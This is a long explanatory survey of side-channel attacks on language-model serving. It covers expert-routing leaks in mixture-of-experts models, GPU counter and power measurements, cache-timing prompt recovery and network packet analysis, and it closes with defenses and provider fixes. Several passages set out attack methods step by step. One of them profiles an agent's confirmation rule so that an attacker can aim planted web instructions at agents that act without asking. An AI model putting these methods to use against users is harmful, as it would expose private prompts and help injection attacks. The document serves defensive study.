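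DeepSeek-V2 Lite selects six experts at each of the 26 recorded layers, or 156 per token. Identifying 99.2 percent of them correctly in answers therefore means about one mistake per token, while 94.3 percent means about nine. The address-translation method also makes mistakes specific to the first and last experts in a layer, whose memory regions include other parts of the model.

The 99.8 percent figure applies only to templates. Free-text prompts were much harder to classify even with perfect records, and Ding and colleagues didn't run the full hardware attack on them. The main tests also ran with no competing workloads on the machine.

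The processor methods also require the attacker to share a core with the victim. To identify individual experts, the attacker must share the model's memory with the victim too, because accessing a separate copy of an expert would reveal nothing about the victim's activity. Ding and colleagues describe this as sharing a software library. Such sharing is plausible when two programs use one model on the same computer, but harder to arrange when each customer has a separate virtual machine and loads their own copy. The attacker must also keep pace with the model, taking a new measurement for each token, about every 90 ms.

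### Who can read a GPU's performance counters?

The performance counters give the most accurate expert loads, but reading them requires permission. Ding and colleagues read them with Nsight, Nvidia's tool for analyzing programs, which they say doesn't require administrator rights.

That claim is weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary user may be able to start the tool without being allowed to see the activity of other people's programs. A machine's owner can control that access, and the researchers worked on their own laboratory server. They list restricting access to performance counters as a possible defense, so they evidently don't expect the counters to be readable everywhere.

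Dividing the GPU can also prevent the attack. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one GPU into instances with separate computing units and memory, so that several customers can use it. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) note in *PAGE404* that each instance has its own performance counters. A customer therefore couldn't use the counters in one instance to count the victim's threads in another.

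Malware with administrator rights might be able to read the counters easily, but it could probably also read the prompt directly from memory, and then it wouldn't need a side channel. The attack is most relevant to machines where several people share an undivided GPU and the operator lets ordinary accounts read its counters.

### Delays from a sleeping accelerator

*GATEBLEED* (2025) describes a timing leak in AMX, a unit inside some Intel processors that speeds up matrix multiplication. To save power, the processor switches the unit off when it is idle, and waking it takes time. An AMX instruction can take up to 20,000 clock cycles longer, or 10 microseconds at 2 billion cycles per second, depending on how recently a program last used the unit. The difference remains visible inside an SGX enclave, a protected area designed to hide a program's data from the rest of the machine.

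This delay directly reveals whether the accelerator has been in use. According to *GATEBLEED*, an attacker can also infer expert routing from the delay, for example in models whose experts differ from one another or models that activate a different number of experts for each token. In such models, one token may use the accelerator more than another.

DeepSeek-V2 Lite, in contrast, has experts of equal size and always selects six. Replacing one expert with another during decode wouldn't change the amount of matrix multiplication, so this signal would be much less informative. The leak could still help an attacker distinguish between designs or phases of work, but it would reveal far less than the per-token record needed to recover words.

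### Inferring an agent's instructions from a shared GPU

An attacker can learn something from routing without identifying any experts. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether an AI agent was following a rule to ask the user before a consequential action, such as deleting files, or a rule to act first. Someone who wants to plant malicious instructions on a web page could use this information to target agents that act without asking.

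The attack relies on time slicing, in which a GPU alternates between programs that share it. The attacker repeatedly runs a tiny program and times each run, which requires no performance counters. Some runs take longer because the GPU switches to the victim's work before they finish, and a series of slow runs shows roughly how long the victim's request took.

The two rules had the same number of tokens, the server had already stored their KV caches when the measurement began, and the same task followed each rule. But the task's tokens attended to the cached rule, so their hidden states differed between the two rules, and the router selected different experts. The software ran each selected expert separately, so a request generally took longer when its tokens used more distinct experts. In the first experiment, requests with the rule that activated more distinct experts took longer for all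 24 tasks.

A larger experiment used 120 scenarios involving six kinds of operation. When the user hadn't approved the action, the attack identified the agent's rule 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. It was still 88.8 percent accurate on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both rules, so that its behavior didn't reveal which rule it had.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker had profiled both rules on exactly the same tasks, knew the order of the requests and could average two requests for each decision. No other customer was using that part of the GPU. The measurements raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which a user or operator might notice. Measuring less often reduced the response time to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5 percent. A successful attack reveals only which of two known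 rules applies, and none of the text in the conversation.

Fu, Shao and colleagues also found that the attacker had to share the victim's MIG instance. An observer in a neighboring instance detected no activity from the victim. In a separate test, they sent a summary of expert routing between instances through changes in power consumption, but a cooperating program deliberately encoded the summary. The test shows that a signal can cross the boundary, but it doesn't show that running an ordinary model produces such a signal.

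### Does the serving software hide the experts?

The *PolicySniff* attack and MoEcho's methods for inferring expert loads target software that runs experts separately. Other software fuses the experts' work into a fixed sequence of GPU operations, so an attacker can't tell from the sequence alone which experts are active.

Fu, Shao and colleagues examined one such implementation in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. All 360 decode steps they recorded started the same series of 216 GPU operations. This suggests that attacks developed on research software may not work on servers with fused operations.

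This doesn't show that those servers are safe, because the researchers checked only decode, while their attack measures prefill. The same series of operations may also take different amounts of time, and the model still has to read the weights of the experts the router selects. So an attack based on memory access might still work where one that counts or times separate experts fails.

### Estimating a user's age from power consumption

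Dividing a GPU into instances doesn't hide its total power use. On the machine that Fu, Liu and colleagues tested, an ordinary account could read this total through Nvidia's management software, even though the victim's model ran in a MIG instance. They investigated whether these readings could reveal private information from earlier in a conversation.

The model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, has a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that summarizes the preceding text. The model updates this state with every token. Private details from earlier messages can remain in the state and affect which experts process later messages, even harmless ones.

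The attacker adds the same eight public tokens to the victim's session and to 15 copies of a reference session, and the server processes all 16 together. The copies of the reference session always activate the same experts as one another. If the victim's session activates different ones, the GPU has to run additional experts and takes longer to finish. The number of times it runs an expert is

$$1{,}920 + Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{\ell=1}^{40}\sum_{t=1}^{8} \left|R_{\ell,t} \setminus A_{\ell,t}\right|.$$

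Here $R_{\ell,t}$ is the set of experts that the victim's session activates for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $A_{\ell,t}$ is the set for the reference session. The expression between the bars counts the experts that the victim's session activates but the reference session does not. The reference sessions alone account for 1,920 runs, because the model selects six experts for each of eight tokens at each of 40 layers. If the reference session uses experts 1 to 6 for a token and the victim's session uses 1 to 4, 7 and 8, $Z$ increases by two.

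In a validation test, $Z$ ranged from 209 to 465, which is 11 to 24 percent more than the reference sessions need. By repeating the work many times, the researchers increased the average delay to about one second. The attacker can detect this delay from when power consumption drops. The delay indicates how much the victim's routing differs from the reference, but not which experts were active.

Fu, Liu and colleagues compared each session with four different references and used the differences to estimate the user's age. They tested this on 60 synthetic people whose comments served as private text. In the version closest to a real service, the average error was 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age of the training group. In a more controlled version, where only the recurrent state came from the private text, the average error was 7.78 years.

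The attack therefore gives only an imprecise estimate of a personal attribute. In the more realistic version, the improvement is less than two years, and the attacker had to add text to the victim's session to achieve it. The test service made this possible by giving the attacker an identifier for each session, but a normal chat service would not let one customer continue another's conversation.

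A second experiment, in which the attacker had physical access to the device, gave stronger results. The researchers built a circuit that performs one of the operations a model uses to read its recurrent state, and measured the circuit's power consumption directly. For 64 people absent from the training data, the attack picked the correct private condition out of four 51 times and the correct secret word out of four 49 times, compared with about 16 times for random guessing. The attack can reveal content, but only by choosing among known possibilities.

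### What else crosses a GPU partition

*PAGE404* examines a more general leak on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. When a GPU program often uses a page in the CPU's memory, the system moves that page to the GPU's own memory. All MIG instances share the software driver that handles these moves. An attacker can trigger moves in their own instance and measure how long each takes. The moves take longer if another customer's program is also keeping the driver busy.

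Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded these delays while 20 different language models ran in another instance. Their best classifier identified the model with a score of about 94 percent (a measure combining precision and recall, averaged across models). When they trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy was 72 percent. An attacker could use the classifier's output to choose which model to profile for a different attack.

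They also estimated the combined length of the prompt and answer. The delays show when a model starts and finishes, and longer text takes more time. The average error was 4.6 tokens, but the test involved only 20 prompts, one small model and a server that handled one request at a time. The researchers tested on a fifth of the recordings and probably trained on other recordings of the same prompts, so the estimate might be less accurate for new prompts.

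*PAGE404* recovers the kind of activity and its length, but not the experts, topics or words involved. Nvidia told the researchers that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue because the information is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection.

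Fu, Liu and colleagues describe two similar attacks, Energon and Behind Bars. Energon identifies a model's family and some of its design choices from power and temperature readings. After the Energon research, Nvidia recommended that operators disable such readings on partitioned GPUs. Behind Bars works across MIG partitions to identify models, estimate the length of text and distinguish prompts of equal length in a mixture-of-experts model. Distinguishing prompts comes closer to revealing their content, although telling known prompts apart is much easier than reading an unknown one.

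### When users' tokens compete for experts

An attacker may not need access to the hardware if the server processes their request in the same batch as the victim's. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how a particular routing rule can then reveal the victim's exact words.

With the rule described so far, the router selects the best experts for each token. Expert-choice routing works the other way around. Each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores for that expert, up to a fixed limit:

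$$K = \frac{B \times L \times \gamma}{N}.$$

Each expert takes $BL\gamma/N$ tokens, where $B$ is the number of texts in the batch, $L$ is their length after padding, $\gamma$ is the average number of experts per token and $N$ is the number of experts. With 32 texts of 40 tokens, eight experts and $\gamma = 1$, each expert takes 160 tokens. Every expert processes the same number of tokens, but tokens from different users compete for the same places. A token that no expert takes skips that step.

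The attacker uses this competition to test guesses. An attacker who already knows the beginning of the victim's prompt sends the same beginning followed by a guess for the next token. If the guess is right, the attacker's token and the victim's have the same hidden state, and so the same score for every expert. The attacker also sends other text that fills all but one of an expert's places, so that the two tokens compete for the last one. When scores tie, the software gives the place to whichever token comes first in the batch.

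| Score of the attacker's token | Attacker's text comes first | Victim's text comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's | Attacker's token gets the place | Attacker's token gets the place |
| Lower than the victim's | Victim's token gets the place | Victim's token gets the place |
| Equal to the victim's | Attacker's token gets the place | Victim's token gets the place |

The attacker sends the batch twice, reversing the order of the two texts. If the attacker's token gets the place only when it comes first, the scores were equal and the guess was right. The attacker can tell whether their token got the place from the model's response to their own text. As in the attacks on prefix caching, they confirm one token and then continue with the next, without seeing a record of the victim's experts.

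An attacker can check a complete guess at the prompt with two queries. The number of guesses needed to recover unknown text grows with $VM^2$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $M$ is the prompt length. The attacker has to try possible tokens at each position in the prompt. They also have to try different positions in the expert's queue because they don't know exactly where the victim's token ranks. In the experiment, recovering the text took about 100 queries per token on average.

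Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words completely, and 4,833 of their 4,838 characters, but they greatly simplified the problem. Each token was a lowercase letter or a space, so there were only 27 possibilities. Trying every token in Mixtral's full vocabulary of 32,000 would take almost 1,200 times as many guesses. They also used only the first two layers of Mixtral-8x7B, set its router to expert choice, and rounded some internal values to make ties occur.

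The attacker also had the model's weights, could control the order of the batch, and could repeatedly place the victim's text in it. Interpreting the responses required a lot of extra computation on the attacker's own copy of the model. In principle, a token could take $2^{DN}$ combinations of experts through $D$ layers with $N$ experts each, which is 65,536 for the two layers tested and would be about $10^{77}$ for 32 such layers. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the attack isn't feasible against real systems in its current form, though they suggest several ways to make it more efficient.

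The attack doesn't work on dense models, where the requests in a batch don't affect one another's computation. It also fails if the router selects experts for each token independently and each expert can accept any number of tokens. Tokens then don't compete for an expert's last place, so reversing the order of the texts changes nothing. Some other routing rules limit how many tokens an expert accepts and drop the excess. Yona and colleagues suspect that these rules could leak prompts in a similar way, but they demonstrated the attack only with expert choice.

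## What does an attacker need, and what makes the attacks fail?

How much an attacker can learn depends on their access and preparation. Recording packet sizes only requires access to network traffic, but exploiting the competition for experts requires unusual control over a server. Preparation matters because most attacks need traces of known prompts. Both the access and the traces are easier to get in a laboratory than against a large commercial service.

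### What an attacker can learn from each position

The table gives the largest recovery of text that researchers have shown from each position, usually under favorable conditions.

| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker needs in advance | Largest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network observer | Sizes, times and directions of encrypted packets | Labeled traffic or answers from the same service | Weiss and colleagues closely reconstructed 27 percent of answers' opening segments, before most providers patched their services in 2024 |
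| Fellow customer | Response times for their own requests, or the number of cached tokens | A way to guess the text, such as a template, and a cache shared with the victim | Wu and colleagues fully recovered 899 of 1,000 instruction prompts on a laboratory server |
| Co-tenant | Effects of the model's work on shared hardware | Records from a copy of the model, and access to the right shared hardware | Ding and colleagues recovered 92.8 percent of the tokens in answers |
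| Reader of logs | The experts selected for each token | Many texts and their routing traces from the same model | Nuriyev and Kulp recovered 91.2 percent of tokens in 32-token passages |
| Host of part of the model | Hidden states, and possibly the KV cache | The model's weights, or many known texts with their hidden states | Qu and colleagues recovered 88.4 percent of tokens from a model with 65 billion parameters |

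The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the positions. But the positions that reveal the most text are generally the hardest for a stranger to reach. An internet provider can record all its customers' traffic but sees only the size and timing of that traffic. A host receives hidden states only for prompts that pass through its machine.

Even an observer who only watches the network needs a recording point on the traffic's path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find AI agents that employees run without permission. The result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the program or user responsible. Stressing these drawbacks helps the study's case for its own detector, which runs on employees' computers instead. Still, a company watching its own network has an easier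 task than most eavesdroppers.

### Preparing with the right prompts

Profiling requires access to the same model or a similar one, suitable known prompts, and conditions that stay stable until the attack.

An attacker can easily get access to a commercial service by opening an account. Carlini and Nasr collected 250 responses to each of two prompts from each OpenAI model they tested. Ding and colleagues' attacks require a copy of the model that the attacker can add measuring code to. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, recording the expert loads of 10,000 prompts took about an hour, because it only required prefill. Recording the experts for 7.7 million answer tokens took 193 hours. The attacker only has to make these recordings once per model.

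Choosing suitable prompts is harder. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on some health templates and tested it on a different one. The table shows how often it identified each detail from DeepSeek-V2 Lite's expert loads.

| Detail | Random guessing | Known template, short prompts | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 0.9% | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| Gender | 50% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Age group | 12.5% | 98.9% | 83.9% |
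| Blood type | 12.5% | 99.8% | 72.3% |

Accuracy fell least for illness, possibly because illnesses usually have longer and more distinctive names than blood types, so new surrounding words are less able to hide their effect on the loads. Accuracy fell much more with the small TinyMixtral model, from 47.3 to 16.6 percent for illness and from 96.4 to 53.6 percent for gender, which is only slightly better than guessing.

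The subject of the training text also affects how well an attacker can reconstruct answers. This table shows the share of tokens that Ding and colleagues recovered from accurate records of which experts the model selected.

| Training text | Varied answers | Medical answers | Financial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 93.6% | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| Medical | 67.8% | 91.5% | 73.4% |
| Financial | 72.2% | 76.0% | 91.9% |
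| All three | 92.6% | 91.7% | 91.4% |

The largest drop, from 93.6 to 67.8 percent, occurred when the attacker had trained on medical text but the answers covered varied subjects. The drop was smaller when the attacker had trained on varied text and the answers were medical, so an attacker who doesn't know the subject should train on varied text. Training on all three datasets almost eliminated the drop, but this doesn't show that the attack works on an unfamiliar subject, because the training data included text from the victim's dataset.

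Similar changes also make attacks on network traffic less accurate. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt, their accuracy at identifying which of ten models had answered fell from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. Changing the temperature lowered it to between 75 and 89 percent. These results are far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, but an eavesdropper who misidentifies the model may use the wrong topic classifier.

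### How long does a profile last?

Even a good profile can become outdated. Carlini and Nasr trained their timing attack against four commercial models on one day, then repeated the attack over the following month without retraining.

The attack remained effective against Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet but gradually became less accurate against GPT-4 Turbo. It worked well against GPT-3.5 Turbo for most of the month, then suddenly became no better than random guessing. Carlini and Nasr suspect that OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-3.5. They couldn't explain the decline for GPT-4, which might have come from frequent small changes to the servers or from changes in how many people were using them.

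This test covered only four models and one month in 2024. It also used Carlini and Nasr's easiest task, telling two known prompts apart. A classifier that has to recognize a topic from smaller differences might become outdated sooner.

However, changing the service doesn't necessarily remove the leak. Carlini and Nasr also compared three successive versions of GPT-4 and found that the attack worked better on each new one, probably because OpenAI had introduced techniques that sped up easy text more. An update may therefore break an attacker's old profile but make the attack more effective once the attacker builds a new one.

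### Interference from other customers

Other programs running on the same machine disturb some hardware measurements. Ding and colleagues ran up to four extra copies of the victim's model at once and measured how many active experts the attacker still identified correctly.

| Method | No competing workloads | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory pages (CPU) | 99.2% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
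| Address translation (GPU) | 94.3% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 68.3% | 68.4% |

Accuracy stopped falling after three workloads because the hardware could run only about three at a time. DeepSeek-V2 Lite makes 156 expert selections per token, so an attacker with 81.4 percent accuracy misses about 29 of them, and one with 68.3 percent accuracy misses about 49. Ding and colleagues didn't test how much text an attacker could recover from such poor records. Even in the quiet tests, the less accurate GPU method recovered noticeably less text than the CPU method, so the loss could be large.

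Ding and colleagues argue that competing workloads have less effect on their two methods for estimating expert loads. Programs on other processor cores don't use the caches that the attacker watches, and the GPU tool labels each operation with the process that started it. But they report no measurements of either method with competing workloads, and an attacker needs permission to see other people's activity to use the GPU tool.

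Those workloads were separate processes, each running its own requests. Batching poses a different problem, because one process then handles several customers' tokens together. Suppose the router picks $k$ of $N$ experts for each token, uses all experts equally often, and chooses independently for each of $m$ customers. The expected share of experts that are active in one decode step is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m.$$

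DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses 6 of its 64 experts for each token. If it chose them uniformly at random, one customer's token would activate 9 percent of the experts, and a batch with one token from each of 16 customers would activate an average of 79 percent, or roughly 51 experts. An attacker who identified all of the active experts still wouldn't know which six the victim's token used. Real routers don't use their experts equally, so the exact share would differ, but a list of active experts becomes less informative as the batch grows.

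Batching also affects timing. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defense against cache attacks, says that testing one request at a time favors the attacker because it makes the timing signal clearer. *CacheSolidarity* found that waiting times on a busy server hide the difference between cache hits and misses.

But batching can create leaks too. *Quantamination* (2026) concerns servers that round numbers using a scale calculated from the whole batch, so one customer's text can affect another's results. The attack uses this effect to recover the victim's tokens one at a time. The attacker and victim must stay in the same batch throughout. *Quantamination* describes this as realistic because moving a request to another batch partway through an answer would take substantial resources, but the attacker must first get into the victim's batch. The attack also assumes that each decode step processes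 only two tokens, the attacker's and the victim's, whereas a large service would normally process many more.

### Does load hide cache hits in practice?

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on attacks against a busy server. Unlike earlier timing attacks on prefix caching, its attack doesn't rely on the response time of the guess itself.

Programs such as vLLM process requests in steps. In each step, the server takes requests in order of arrival, up to a token limit, and it starts the next step immediately if any work remains. When a cache hit shortens the work on one prompt, the server gets to every request waiting behind it sooner. On an idle server, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier.

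The attacker sends several requests just before and after the guess, each asking for one token of output, and counts the number of steps in which they finish. A cache hit can reduce this number. Ordinary queueing delays barely affect the count, so the method is more reliable under load than timing a single response.

Sun and Xiao tested the attack on one vLLM server by replaying a public record of requests to a real service, at up to half the server's capacity. They measured the attack's advantage, which is its recall minus its false-positive rate, so 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would give an advantage of 0.98. For texts of at least 256 tokens, a single guess with its accompanying requests had an advantage of at least 0.98.

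The attack can fail if another customer's request arrives among the attacker's. If others arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the probability that none arrives during a window of $w$ seconds is

$$P(\text{no interruption}) = e^{-\lambda w}.$$

At half capacity, the server received 2.27 other requests per second. Checking a text of 1,024 tokens takes 51 requests. Sun and Xiao calculate that if the attacker sends all 51 within about 76 ms, the full window lasts about 98 ms and stays clear of other requests 80 percent of the time. That guarantees an advantage of at least about 0.6, which the attack exceeded in the replay. With more than about ten other requests per second, even sending all 51 at once wouldn't keep the window clear that often. If the provider enforces its limits second by second, the attacker also needs an allowance of about 3,000 requests per minute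 or several accounts.

Large services add another obstacle by spreading requests over many servers. Sun and Xiao tested groups of two and four servers behind a router that tends to send prompts with the same beginning to the same server. They also tested two other types of GPU, and a model with 70 billion parameters running at up to a quarter of capacity. Across these tests, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 for texts of at least 4,096 tokens. If a router ignores what each server has cached, a guess tests only the server it happens to reach. If only one of ten servers has cached the text, a guess routed at random would reach that server a tenth of the time.

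These results weaken the claim that load makes cache attacks impractical, but they don't show that anyone can read strangers' prompts on a commercial service. The attack confirms that someone sent a text the attacker already has. The major providers also keep separate caches for different accounts or organizations, so the attacker has to share an account with the victim, for instance through a gateway that pools its customers. An attacker who can see the reported number of cached tokens, as in the gateway tests by Sun, Cai and colleagues, doesn't need timing, so server load adds no noise.

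*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) also took measurements from a production service, comparing the delays a client saw between tokens with how full the server's KV cache was. It used 2.12 million paired measurements from one server and 336,467 time windows from a service that alternated requests between two. The delays still indicated how full the cache was with two servers, though less well than with one. Some timing information therefore survives simple load balancing, but here it concerned how busy the servers were, which affects every customer's delays. The topic of a single prompt probably has a much smaller effect.

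### Are laboratory results too optimistic?

Researchers usually know where a conversation begins, which topics are possible and which model the victim is using, but real attackers may know none of this. Carlini and Nasr acknowledge that their test with medical and programming conversations was not fully open, because real users can talk about anything. Pouryousef and colleagues note that research on identifying websites from encrypted traffic had the same problem, and that later studies with real traffic showed laboratory performance may not carry over.

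Classification gets harder as the number of candidates grows, and how much harder depends on the attacker's method. When Pouryousef and colleagues increased the number of candidate models from 5 to 20, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 92.2 percent with their full set of traffic statistics, and from 76.0 to 48.8 percent with a simpler set. The correct model was always among the candidates, so the experiment didn't test how a classifier would handle a model absent from its training data.

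Attackers can respond to some of these difficulties. The simplest response to an outdated profile is to collect a new one. An attacker can regularly send known prompts to the service and retrain the classifier when it begins to misidentify them. A new profile wouldn't help with old recordings, though, because the service's signature may have changed since they were made. Someone who stores traffic to analyze later therefore has to profile the service at the time of recording.

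Observing the same person repeatedly can also help if the errors are independent. But some attacks need repetition even for one result. Fu, Liu and colleagues tried to estimate people's ages from power consumption, and the more controlled version of their experiment needed 320 seconds of scheduled measurements per person, during which the server repeated the same work many times. A co-tenant watching an ordinary conversation may see each answer only once.

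An attacker can also act only on the clearest cases. Carlini and Nasr's attack on GPT-3.5 could label more than half of the responses without a mistake, though it only had to choose between two prompts. In their projection for rare topics, McDonald and Bar Or likewise accept low recall to avoid false alarms. This approach suits an organization that monitors many people, but is much less useful to someone who wants to know what one person asked.

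The objection about realism applies more strongly to Ding and colleagues' attacks than to McDonald and Bar Or's. McDonald and Bar Or recorded traffic from live commercial services, so their measurements included whatever batching, load balancing and hardware changes those services used. The main uncertainty is how their classifiers would handle the full range of real conversations. Ding and colleagues face the same uncertainty, and they ran their attacks on a single laboratory machine. They leave models spread over several GPUs to future work. A co-tenant on one of those GPUs might see only some of the experts, although traffic between the GPUs could be a new source of information.

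## How can timing leaks be closed, and what does it cost?

Leaks through network traffic and leaks through shared caches need different remedies. A provider can protect against eavesdroppers, who see only packets, by changing how it sends the answer. Another customer can measure the effects of a shared cache, so the provider must restrict who can reuse it or hide the time that reuse saves. All of these remedies slow responses or use more bandwidth or computing power.

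### Four ways to disguise network traffic

Padding adds meaningless text to each packet. If the amount is random, padding hides the length of individual tokens but leaves their number and timing unchanged. Its effect also averages out over a long answer. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 20 characters to each packet, with every amount equally likely. An eavesdropper can no longer tell "no" from "illegal" by the size of one packet. But over 400 packets, the average padding will typically be within about 0.3 characters of 10, so a classifier could still distinguish two topics if the tokens on one were a full character longer on average. Padding every packet to the same size would hide token lengths completely, but every packet would have to be as large as the largest one.

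Grouping puts several tokens into one packet. The eavesdropper then sees only the sum of their lengths and has fewer delays to measure. The total length of the answer remains visible.

Dummy packets contain no part of the answer. Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from telling them apart from real ones, so they disturb the sequences of both packet sizes and delays. The real tokens still arrive on time, but the service sends more data.

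The strongest method is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, with dummy packets whenever no token is ready. This hides differences in packet size and timing while the answer is being sent, including the timing patterns from speculative decoding. Sending packets faster than the server generates tokens requires more dummy packets, while sending them more slowly delays the answer. If a server generates 400 tokens in 8 seconds and the service sends one every 25 ms, the user waits 10 seconds for the whole answer. The duration still reveals the answer's length unless the service keeps sending dummy packets up to a fixed limit.

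### How much delay does grouping add?

Suppose a model generates one token every 20 ms and the service sends them in groups of five. The first token of each group has to wait for four more, which takes 80 ms. The second waits 60 ms, and the fifth doesn't wait at all. In general, with groups of $N$ tokens and $\tau$ milliseconds per token,

$$\text{longest wait} = (N-1)\tau, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{(N-1)\tau}{2}.$$

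The table shows the effect on a 400-token answer if each packet carries 150 bytes of formatting, about as much as Carlini and Nasr saw around each token from Claude 3 Opus.

| Tokens per packet | Packets | Extra wait for the first text | Average wait per token | Formatting sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 ms | 0 ms | 60,000 bytes |
| 5 | 80 | 80 ms | 40 ms | 12,000 bytes |
| 20 | 20 | 380 ms | 190 ms | 3,000 bytes |
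| 100 | 4 | 1,980 ms | 990 ms | 600 bytes |
| 400 (no streaming) | 1 | 7,980 ms | 3,990 ms | 150 bytes |

Grouping tokens does not delay the complete answer, because the last token is sent without waiting. It also reduces traffic, unlike the other three methods. Small groups therefore have little drawback, but large groups provide protection by sacrificing the immediate response that streaming is meant to provide.

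### How well do these defenses work?

McDonald and Bar Or tested three of these methods against Whisper Leak, their attack that detects conversations about money laundering. For random padding, they recorded new traffic from a Microsoft service with the defense on and off. For grouping and dummy packets, they altered existing recordings to simulate the defenses. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for a classifier that uses both sizes and timing.

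| Defense | Service | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was highly vulnerable and the defenses helped it less than they helped most other models. In the simulation, groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. McDonald and Bar Or don't know why GPT-4o mini was an exception.

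Real services that group tokens, such as Alibaba's and Anthropic's, leaked more than the simulation suggests. This may be because the simulation used groups of a fixed size. If the number of tokens per packet in a real service varies with the text or the speed of generation, the grouping itself may leak information.

The benefit of dummy packets varied even more. For a classifier that used only sizes, they reduced the score from 90.0 to 72.1 percent for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but only from 98.2 to 93.8 percent for GPT-4o mini. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score rose slightly, from 81.0 to 81.7 percent. Classifiers that used only timing usually lost between 3 and 8 percentage points. The dummy packets doubled or tripled traffic. McDonald and Bar Or still prefer them to a constant rate because dummy packets don't slow the answer, and bandwidth usually costs a provider less than computation.

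### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral changed

Providers have mainly adopted random padding. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and AI services company, introduced it in March 2024 after Weiss and colleagues showed how to reconstruct answers from token lengths. After McDonald and Bar Or reported Whisper Leak in June 2025, OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed responses, which holds random text of varying length. According to Microsoft, its Azure service later copied this approach, and Mistral added a parameter called "p" with a similar effect. OpenAI and xAI made their changes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. As of November 2025, some other providers had declined to make changes and several had not replied.

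Microsoft no longer considers the attack on Azure a practical risk, although padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Even with a score near 93 percent, an attacker looking for a rare topic might raise mostly false alarms. In the main experiment, the attack on the same Azure model scored 93.4 percent without padding, but its projected precision was only 1.5 percent at 20 percent recall. McDonald and Bar Or give no such projection for padded traffic. They also work for Microsoft, so the company is relying on its own test of the fix.

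Microsoft also advises users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, choose a provider with defenses, turn off streaming or use a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN hides from the local network which service someone is using, but it doesn't necessarily change packet sizes and timing.

The benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues published in September 2026 adds little direct evidence on these fixes. They discuss padding, grouping and dummy packets but tested only rewording prompts and changing the temperature. Both changes made it harder to identify which model had answered, but the classifier was trained only on unmodified traffic, and an attacker who expected the changes could include them in the training data. The researchers didn't test either change against the classifier that identifies the type of prompt.

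The benchmark suggests that hiding a single signal isn't enough. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all packet-size statistics, the classifier still identified the model 95.8 percent of the time, about as often as with the full set. But the remaining statistics included the number of bytes in each burst, which overlaps with packet size. Real padding would also change the bursts, so this result doesn't measure how well padding works. The researchers conclude that a defense has to reshape the traffic as a whole.

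### Separate caches and salts

For prefix caching, the simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. A server can do this without dividing its memory. Programs such as vLLM store the cache in blocks and look up each block by a key, a number computed from its content. The key also depends on the key of the previous block, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. A salt is an extra value that enters the first key:

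$$k_1 = H(\text{salt}, b_1), \qquad k_i = H(k_{i-1}, b_i) \quad \text{for } i > 1.$$

Here $b_i$ is the text of block $i$, $k_i$ is its key and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. Two customers with different salts get different keys for every block, even if their prompts are identical, so neither can get a hit on the other's cached blocks, but each can still reuse their own.

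Keeping a separate cache for each customer makes the server repeat work. Suppose 1,000 customers use the same 2,000-token template on a server that processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second. With a shared cache, the server processes the template once, in 0.2 seconds. With separate caches, it processes the template 1,000 times, which takes 200 seconds of computation, and stores 1,000 copies.

The delay from separate caches depends on how much different customers' prompts overlap. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches increased the time to first token by 2 to 9 percent for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8 to 39 percent for one with 70 billion. In one collection of conversations, 31 percent of the text could be reused within a user's own requests and 9 percent across users, so separate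 caches would preserve most of the reuse. In a collection of varied tasks, the figures were 0 and 63 percent, so separate caches would preserve none of it.

Most large providers accept this cost, although they draw the boundary in different places. The table follows the summary of their policies in *CacheSolidarity*.

| Service | Who can share a cache by default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organization |
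| Anthropic | Users in the same workspace |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of the same subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of the same account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of the same project |
| vLLM | Everyone who uses the server |

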